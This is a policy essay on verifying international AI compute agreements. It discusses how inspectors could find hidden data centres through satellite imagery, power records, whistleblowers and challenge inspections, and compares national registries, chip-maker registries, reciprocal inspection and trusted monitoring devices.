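Epoch AI searches for AI data centres using public sources. Its researchers find leads in news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases, then look for each site in satellite images. The combination of cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse or factory.

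In November 2025 the sites in Epoch AI's database held about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026 the estimate had risen to 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Neither figure is a detection rate, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024. Most of its entries are in the United States, where companies advertise their projects and many local governments publish permits.

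Satellites are better at checking a known site than at finding a new one. On 21 April 2025, the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its "steel structures" were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares this statement with an image from 3 April that shows unfinished foundations. The steelwork was only nearing completion in August, although the developer may have meant something else by "steel structures".

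The same study warns that analysts may be unable to find even very large data centres without knowing roughly where to look, because the buildings can be too generic. For example, Epoch AI's researchers spotted a group of Amazon buildings in Mississippi after reading which county they were in. A government that was building in secret would not disclose the county.

The evidence on the smallest data centres that satellites can reveal comes mainly from one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, to recognise data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts (MW) and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

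Four sites are too few to establish how well the method works on small data centres. A classifier that normally caught half of them would miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the smallest size the method can reliably detect could be well below 10 MW. A program that examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would also give analysts 10,000 false leads to check.

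Koopmanschap and Barten also attribute the limit to small data centres using the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
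| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of American commercial buildings |

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and one with 100 fits into a shipping container. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would look odd.

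The 10 MW figure is only a rough guide. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as builders pack more power into each building. A 10 MW site will also have more computing power as chips become more efficient. If a new chip does twice as much work per watt, the site's capacity will rise from 10,000 H100-equivalents to 20,000.

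### Electricity, permits and purchases

A data centre draws almost the same amount of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. A steady 10 MW load would be obvious to a power company, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency sites, some as large as 500 MW. Electricity records can narrow a search but cannot show which buildings contain AI chips. They would be most useful alongside images, because a building disguised as a warehouse might still use far more power than a warehouse needs.

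In a state that is cheating, the power company probably answers to the government. The government might also be able to power a large hidden site without using the grid. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 MW, and they point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

Permits are useful where governments enforce them against private companies. In the United States, data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list their number and size. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After complaints, the company began dismantling the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

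A government hiding its own data centre has no reason to publish a permit for it. Inspectors might learn more from foreign companies that sold the government transformers, generators or chillers, much as the IAEA used purchase records in Syria. These goods have many other uses, so an order would justify a closer look at the buyer but would not prove that it had a secret data centre.

### When a state tries to hide the site

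Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to hide them, but that detection weakens sharply below that size. They cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state tries to conceal them. They think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal, but stress that researchers have studied concealment very little. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than public research suggests.

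A state could hide a data centre underground or inside a factory that already has large power lines and cooling towers, but the data centre would still have to release its heat. HotSat-2, a British satellite launched in March 2026, can map heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, which might reveal warm roofs and chillers. It would be less helpful if the data centre were inside a steelworks, which gives off a lot of heat itself.

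Seismic sensors could pick up vibrations from underground cooling equipment, but someone would have to place them near the suspected site, and the operator could fit dampers to reduce the vibrations. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, not to search a country. Intercepting network traffic has a similar weakness, because most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre.

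A state might also hide a data centre underwater. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could train a model there using 100,000 H100-equivalents. Power and cooling looked feasible. The data centre would need 150 to 200 MW, and existing submarine cables carry more than that. The heat would probably be undetectable from above, except in shallow, calm water.

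Repairs would be much harder in a sealed capsule on the seabed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many network faults need a technician to unplug or clean a part, which nobody could do inside the capsule. A state could install many spare connections, but that would be expensive and take a lot of time.

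Building a data centre at sea would also attract attention. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and outsiders can normally track them through their transponders. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would be more likely to hide a data centre on land, either underground or inside an industrial site.

### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Governments with strong intelligence services would look for hidden data centres whether or not an agreement required it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' help. An international inspectorate would then face the IAEA's long-standing problem of relying on information that a rival of the inspected state had selected.

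People who work at a secret site could provide information that does not come from a rival government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It lists satellite images among the less robust supplements. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

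Suppose *n* people know about a secret site, and each independently has a chance *p* of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each insider independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a site, the chance that at least one does so is 87 per cent for a site with 200 insiders and 18 per cent for one with 20. On this reasoning, small sites are harder to discover through insiders as well as from space.

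The formula can badly overstate the chance of exposure because it assumes that people decide independently whether to report, even though the same government can threaten them all. Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq's nuclear programme, for example, employed 27,000 people. If each had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it, a report would have been almost certain. Yet the defector who helped inspectors understand Iraq's main enrichment method came forward only after the 1991 war.

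A government can also keep staff from knowing that their work is a violation. An engineer who maintains chillers at a military data centre may not know whether the site is in the compute registry, and cannot check if the registry is secret. An inspectorate could let people ask confidentially whether an address is registered, and a question about an unlisted address would give inspectors a lead. The engineer would still need a safe way to contact the inspectorate and, in many countries, a way to leave.

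Inspectors could test a lead by interviewing different employees and comparing their answers. Interviews are less useful if the government has coached the staff, as Hamza said Iraq did before IAEA visits. Baker and colleagues suggest that better lie detectors might eventually help, but warn that governments could abuse them.

### Challenge inspections

A tip or a satellite image gives inspectors a reason to visit a building, but they need access to find out what is inside. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections. The IAEA's special inspection is a weak model because inspectors can't enter unless the accused state agrees. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has stronger rules.

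Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The convention's Executive Council can block a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, would instead require at least 30 of its council's 51 members to vote for an inspection.

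The choice of rule would matter a lot in an agreement led by the United States and China, since each would be the other's main suspect. If both had to approve every inspection, neither would have to admit inspectors. The chemical convention's rule avoids this, but makes it easier for a rival to demand entry to a military base to spy on it. A yearly limit on requests could discourage this, because a government that used up its requests on spying would have none left for a real suspicion.

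The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. The state then has up to 36 hours to bring them to the edge of the site and up to 108 hours from their arrival to let them inside. Within 12 hours of their arrival, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. Trucks could therefore leave unrecorded for a full day after the notice.

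A state could remove the chips from an undeclared data centre in a day. At 32 per rack, 10,000 H100s fill about 313 racks, which 79 trucks could carry at four racks each. That is fewer trucks than inspectors saw leaving Fallujah in 1991. Inspectors would then find only the cooling plant and the substation, with no chemical residue to sample.

An AI agreement would need to protect the evidence before inspectors entered the building. The accusing government could arrange satellite coverage before requesting an inspection. Inspectors already stationed in the country could go to the exits at once and search departing vehicles, so that any delay in letting them into the building would do less damage.

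**What the state may hide.** Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by covering equipment, logging off computers and turning off displays. These measures would be a problem in a data centre, where inspectors need to examine the computers themselves. The agreement could have inspectors first open the racks and count the AI chips, which they could do without reading any data. They would examine what the chips had been computing only if the site held more chips than the agreement allowed.

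Chemical inspectors can also agree to enter a random selection of rooms rather than all of them. Suppose a military complex has 50 server rooms, and 5 contain undeclared AI chips. Inspectors who enter 10 rooms at random have a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five, and entering 20 raises this to 93 per cent. These odds hold only if the state cannot move equipment between rooms during the visit.

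The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state no right to refuse an inspection, but inspectors cannot force their way in. If the state refuses, the other members can suspend its rights under the convention, recommend collective measures against it and take serious cases to the United Nations. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Other governments could then respond without having to prove what was in the building, a burden that complicated the Syrian case.

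An innocent government might refuse an inspection to protect a military secret. The agreement could give the state a short, fixed time to propose another way to settle the question before its refusal counts as a violation. For example, inspectors could count the chips with everything else covered. A state that rejected every such alternative would have a much weaker excuse.

These powers are useful only if governments use them. In the chemical convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection. A request can expose an intelligence source and prompt a similar request in return, and the accuser loses credibility if inspectors find nothing. If inspections were frequent, each one might seem less like an accusation, but members would have to start requesting them before a crisis.

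### How small a hidden site still matters

Whether satellites can find dangerous sites depends on how much computation the agreement permits. Four of the eight proposals limit each training run to a fixed number of operations, from 10^24 to 10^27. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a hidden cluster would take the following times to reach those limits.

| Limit on operations | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
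|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10^25 | 4 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10^27 | 32 years | 3 years | 4 months |

A site too small for satellites to recognise would take years to break a limit of 10^27, so inspectors could concentrate on larger sites. But a site that looks like a hotel from above could take less than two weeks to break a limit of 10^24, the one used in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues.

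Better training methods would make small sites more dangerous over time. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, 10,000 chips will be able to do in about two years what takes 100,000 today. An agreement would then have to lower its limit to cover the same abilities, and searchers would have to look for smaller buildings.

A state could also divide a training run among several sites. Each of ten sites with 10,000 chips would be less conspicuous than a single site with 100,000, although slower connections between them would make training less efficient. But searchers would have more sites to find. If they have a 10 per cent chance of finding each site, they have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten, which could lead them to others. Splitting the cluster therefore helps the state only if it makes each site much harder to find.

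### How much computing power might stay hidden

*Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, describes a future agreement under which the United States and China jointly monitor AI chips. The project's estimate of what verification could achieve is among the more optimistic. It gives an 80 per cent range for the share of the world's computing power that would remain unmonitored, and the lower end is about 0.1 per cent.

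Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, reports an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 per cent hidden. This is a percentage of each country's own chips, so it can't be compared directly with a share of the world total. If a country with a tenth of the world's chips hid 1.5 per cent of them, it would be hiding 0.15 per cent of the total.

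The estimate assumes that most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and that investigators could trace the rest through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Both governments would also have to order their companies to cooperate and let the other side's auditors in.

Smuggling is the clearest reason to doubt that records would be enough. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips would add 660,000 H100-equivalents to the 1.12 million that the public data attribute to China:

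0.66 million ÷ (1.12 million + 0.66 million) ≈ 37 per cent

If those figures are right, more than a third of China's AI computing power could be missing from the suppliers' records for China. Reaching 98.5 per cent would then depend on finding the data centres that hold the missing chips or on China declaring them. Many of these chips may be in large, visible data centres, where inspectors could count them easily, so the estimate could still be right. But it would rely heavily on physical searches and inspections.

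Even 0.1 per cent of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would be about 20,000, enough to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in 14 hours. In one branch of the *Plan A* scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, or 0.25 per cent of the world's total of about 200 million. Those chips could reach the same limit in about half an hour.

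*Plan A* can accommodate this because it allows AI development to continue, with monitored developers using far more computing power than any secret project. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a country using its hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The calculation depends partly on how quickly the secret project learns of better training methods, because each improvement would let it do more with its hidden chips.

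## Whether AI verification should rest on national accounting

The optimistic estimates in *Plan A* depend on both governments cooperating. A government that meant to cheat could order its companies to open their books and still keep one project out of them. That possibility is the main reason to doubt that verification should start from national registries.

### The argument against

The case against national accounting has three premises and a conclusion:

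1. Governments are the parties most able to break an AI agreement and hide it.
2. A government controls its own national registry.
3. A check that passes only through a suspect gives no assurance about that suspect.
4. So a national registry cannot carry the main weight of verification.

Companies own most AI chips, so a company could break an agreement without its government's help. Hiding the violation would be harder for a company than for a government, because the company would have to deceive regulators, its power supplier and many of its own staff, while a government can order all of them to keep quiet. Scher and Thiergart expect governments to be involved in major future AI projects and treat well-resourced states as the main threat. Governments are therefore the most dangerous cheats, although a company acting alone might finish a small banned training run before anyone noticed.

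Governments differ in how much they control what a registry contains. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American law would make American companies obey a treaty, while China's Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. Their evidence is Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control, which are weak guides to AI chips. The contrast is partly right, since American companies can go to court and American newspapers can publish leaks. But the American government has classified data centres too, and China could not rely on American courts or newspapers to find out what they held. Both governments would control their own filings but not the records of foreign suppliers.

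The third premise follows from the fact that a cheating government can file exactly the register an honest one would. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a government has a hidden data centre. A tidy register arrives. Since honest and dishonest governments would both send one, the chance is still 10 per cent. Now suppose outsiders carry out a search that would find a hidden data centre 60 per cent of the time, and it finds nothing. The chance falls to

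(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4 per cent

If a state's own accounts can't be trusted, all the reassurance comes from the search for undeclared activity. But that premise applies only to checks that depend entirely on the suspected state. North Korea's false account of its nuclear history was useful to inspectors because they could compare it with their own samples, and the main AI proposals all add some outside check to the government's figures.

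Baker and colleagues give another reason to accept the conclusion. They divide verification into tasks, such as checking what declared chips have computed and searching for undeclared data centres, and point out that a rational cheat will choose the task at which inspectors are worst. If inspectors catch 95 per cent of cheating with declared chips but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, a cheat will build a hidden data centre, and inspectors will catch about 20 per cent of violations, however accurately they count the declared chips.

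The argument therefore succeeds against using a registry as evidence that nothing is missing. It does not show that governments should stop filing registries.

### What only a government can do

Companies will not reliably report their chips unless a law compels them, and only states can pass and enforce such laws. Even a design that bypasses national registries needs states' legal power. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that chip makers report to an international body, but they accept that it might have no formal authority over sovereign states. National customs services would have to seize undeclared chips, and national export agencies would have to refuse licences to suspicious buyers.

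A declaration also gives a government a duty that others can show it has broken. Once a government signs a list it calls complete, an unlisted hall of AI chips is a violation, and nobody has to prove what the chips were computing. Without the list, the government could say it never promised to disclose the building.

National accounting also works well for catching private violators. Baker and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect a host government to notice a company's violation before an international inspector does, and they suggest requiring the government to report what it finds. If inspectors later discovered a banned project that the host had not reported, that would suggest the host was complicit. This would be weak evidence by itself, because the national authority might have missed the project, as South Korea said its authorities had missed its scientists' enrichment experiments.

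A list of chips also reveals less than an account of what they do, which may include a developer's models and training methods. An enemy could use the chips' addresses as a target list, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Both countries could retaliate if attacked, whereas a weaker country would have more reason to worry, as Iran's fears about revealing the location of its uranium show.

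### Four designs compared

Governments could organise the checking in at least four ways.

| Design | Who produces the evidence | What a cheating state can falsify | Cost in secrecy | If one party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National registries with international inspection | The government, then inspectors who test its entries | It can leave out whole sites | Low for a list of chips, higher for visits to military sites | Visits and updates stop |
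| An international registry fed by chip makers | Chip makers, suppliers and buyers | The output of its own factories, and where chips go after sale | Mostly commercial, such as sales figures and customers' names | Foreign sellers keep their records, but the leaver's own production drops out of sight |
| Reciprocal inspection between rivals | The government, then its rival's inspectors and satellites | It can leave out whole sites | High, as a rival's staff enter sensitive places | The other side stops cooperating too, but satellites keep working |
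| Monitoring equipment that both sides trust | Devices inside declared data centres | Little at those sites if the devices are secure, and anything elsewhere | Low if the devices work, severe if they leak | The devices stop reporting and the chips remain |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which combines national registries with international inspection, is the closest AI equivalent of the nuclear system. International inspectors have the advantage that they do not all answer to one rival. But if a government expelled them, their knowledge would quickly go out of date. If a country's stock of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent growth in world sales, a register no longer updated would cover only 40 per cent of the stock after 12 months.

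Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an international registry of high-performance chips. Each chip would get a cryptographic identity at the factory, and the registry would record every later change of owner or location. Chip makers would report to the registry how many chips they made and who bought them. Auditors would arrive without warning and compare these reports with factory logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large users.

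Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips rather than buildings partly because hidden sites can be small. A site with 5,000 H100 chips needs about 6 MW, roughly the demand of 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could hide it. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips, and a government could still afford a training run split among them if that raised its cost by 30 per cent. Chip factories are easier to watch, since fewer than 20 made the relevant chips when Scher and Thiergart wrote. They would still monitor both chips and buildings, because each method can catch what the other misses.

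Registering chips at the factory makes it harder for a state to omit imported chips, but it shifts power towards the countries that make them. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that American and European agencies, together with Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, could define which chips to cover. Violators could lose access to lithography machines, design software and firmware updates. These penalties would hurt China far more than the United States, so Chinese officials might reasonably see the registry as a form of American export control. If the United States left, the registry would no longer receive reports from the largest chip designers.

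### New START as a model of reciprocal checking

The United States and Russia had no inspectorate above them, so they inspected each other. Under the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START), which entered into force in February 2011, each could deploy up to 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each country gave the other a database of the types and locations of its missiles, bombers and launchers, and marked every missile and bomber with a unique identifier. Russia also gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, which helped American satellites track it.

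Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were at operational bases, where inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. The same approach would suit a count of AI chips.

The system still began with national accounts, because each government compiled its own database. It differed from a national registry under the IAEA's model because the party with the most to lose from a false entry did the checking, and an American inspector had no reason to overlook a Russian warhead.

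Random checks of this kind work best against slow violations. Suppose a country had 500 deployed missiles and had secretly added warheads to 50 of them. Ten random checks a year would have had a

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 per cent

chance of finding at least one. A government planning a build-up over several years would have had to take that risk repeatedly. By contrast, a hidden cluster could finish a banned training run within days, so an AI agreement would need some form of monitoring between visits.

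The negotiators also chose limits that inspectors could check. They counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, because bombers did not normally have weapons on board for inspectors to count. They set no limit on warheads in storage. An AI agreement might likewise limit the number of chips in a building, which inspectors can count, even though this is only a rough measure of what a country's AI can do.

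Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped sending data, and the United States responded in kind. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, American officials still judged that Russia had not gone far above the limits, though it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times in 2024. They based the suspicion about warheads on national technical means. A government whose rival left an AI agreement would be worse off, because satellites might show a data centre but not how many chips it held or what they were computing. New START expired on 5 February 2026, and the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reported that nobody was negotiating a replacement.

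### Equipment that both sides trust

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues look for a system that could cover even secret military computing. They deliberately make the pessimistic assumptions that developers can spread training across small data centres with little loss, that training methods improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for work that a treaty may have to regulate.

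Under the proposal, ordinary data centres would contain simple devices built only for verification. The two sides would also set up a separate data centre that both had verified, where they could test confidential information without revealing it. For example, a Chinese laboratory might submit the record of a training run, and the Americans would learn only whether the run had stayed within the limit.

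Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons. The five-year estimate depends on each side becoming confident that the other has not tampered with the equipment. Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes how to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design.

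Trusted devices would do more than any other method to show what declared chips were doing, but a government would install them only in data centres it had declared. This design therefore depends on the national registry being complete at least as much as the others do.

Baker and colleagues would combine several methods. Besides whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, they propose security features in the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors such as power meters. They consider these six layers largely independent. If three independent layers each caught half of all violations, together they would catch

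1 − 0.5^3 ≈ 88 per cent

The layers would be less independent in a country whose government controlled the building, the cables and the staff. That government could disable the taps and sensors and prevent interviews at the same time by closing one site to inspectors. A foreign seller's records and a rival's intelligence would still be available, so an agreement gains more from sources controlled by different parties than from several devices in the same room. Baker and colleagues do not say who should run the checks, and their layers could be part of any of the four designs.

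### Why better monitoring may not help

Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that stronger verification can make an agreement harder to reach. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would tolerate, not a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection.

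Daley expects AI to produce a vicious circle. Records of when chips were busy or broken could reveal a laboratory's schedule, or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power for a crisis. A government that fears this will withhold data, which will make its rival less certain and lead it to demand more access. Better AI tools would help the rival find violations, but would also help it extract secrets from the same records, including old ones it had stored.

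Daley's remedy is to let the inspected government check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, though he admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. His argument is a reason to start with a count of chips, which reveals little about how a laboratory works. It also weakens the case for adding another sensor whenever a doubt arises.

Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful AI verification "almost impossible" against an adversary, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that inspectors could see. They want the United States to deny chips to China instead of negotiating. They are right that a count of chips cannot distinguish good uses from bad ones. But they also say that inspectors could not check how much computing a country does. The amount of computing depends on physical chips, which inspectors can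 count.

Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, export controls, has a similar weakness, because it works only if officials know where chips end up. They acknowledge that buyers have got around the controls with false paperwork and rented cloud computing. Export controls do have one advantage over verification, because a seller does not need China's consent to withhold a chip, whereas a verifier needs access to Chinese sites. But the controls do nothing to reassure China about the United States.

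### Inspecting the strongest parties

The IAEA mainly inspects states without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states are not required to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. An AI agreement could not exempt the United States and China in this way, because they would be the countries most able to build what it banned.

The most serious problem with using the IAEA as a model is that the state keeping the accounts may itself be cheating. The IAEA's last resort is the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Neither would accept the powers that inspectors had in Iraq after its defeat. An international inspectorate would probably depend on both for money and intelligence, and would find it hard to accuse either. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals does not cover how the two countries would check each other's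 domestic enforcement.

The main penalty for cheating between equals is that the other side can stop complying too, which deters a government only if it values the agreement. Daley points out that some nuclear treaties rested on rough equality and on each side's ability to destroy the other, and that there may be no such balance in AI. A government that expected its lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to give its rival early warning. If neither government was confident of a lasting lead, both might prefer limited monitoring to being surprised.

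Equal inspection rights could still give unequal assurance. Suppose one country has 200 large AI data centres and another has 50. If each may make 20 visits a year, the first can inspect 40 per cent of its rival's sites and the second only 10 per cent. Setting visits in proportion to the number of sites would correct this, but the country with more data centres would have to admit four times as many inspections. The two countries would probably have to negotiate the numbers, as the Americans and Soviets tried to do in 1963.

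The politics have been mixed in 2026. After New START expired, the Federation of American Scientists thought it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors would visit one another's territory soon. By October, however, the American government was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

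Researchers from the United States and China are studying the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) want governments to turn broad commitments into specific claims that others can check. They say more research and testing are needed to find arrangements both sides could accept.

National registries with international inspectors would be more workable in smaller countries that host AI chips, because the United States and China could press those countries to cooperate. The smaller countries would have good reason to object if the United States and China accepted only weaker checks on themselves.

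### The minimum checks for each design

A government's declaration deserves trust only if a lie would be at serious risk of exposure by evidence the government does not control. The checks needed to create that risk depend on the design of the verification system.

- **National registries with international inspection** need foreign suppliers' sales records, random counts of chips by serial number, and challenge inspections that the accused state cannot veto.
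- **A registry fed by chip makers** needs inspectors inside the factories, including those in the suspected state, to count both working chips and rejects. It also needs an inventory of chips sold before registration began, and regular visits to confirm that chips are still where the registry places them.
- **Reciprocal inspection** needs an exchange of complete site lists, short-notice visits to places the rival chooses, and a right to visit unlisted sites. Cameras or other monitors must cover the time between visits.
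- **Trusted monitoring equipment** needs both sides to take apart randomly chosen devices and guard the rest against tampering. They also need a rule that a silent device leads to a prompt visit, and a separate search for data centres that have no devices.

Governments could exchange site lists, obtain sales records and begin counting chips well before trusted devices were ready. An agreement reached in the next year or two would therefore have to start with national declarations. Its members would need outside records and a right to visit unlisted sites from the first day.
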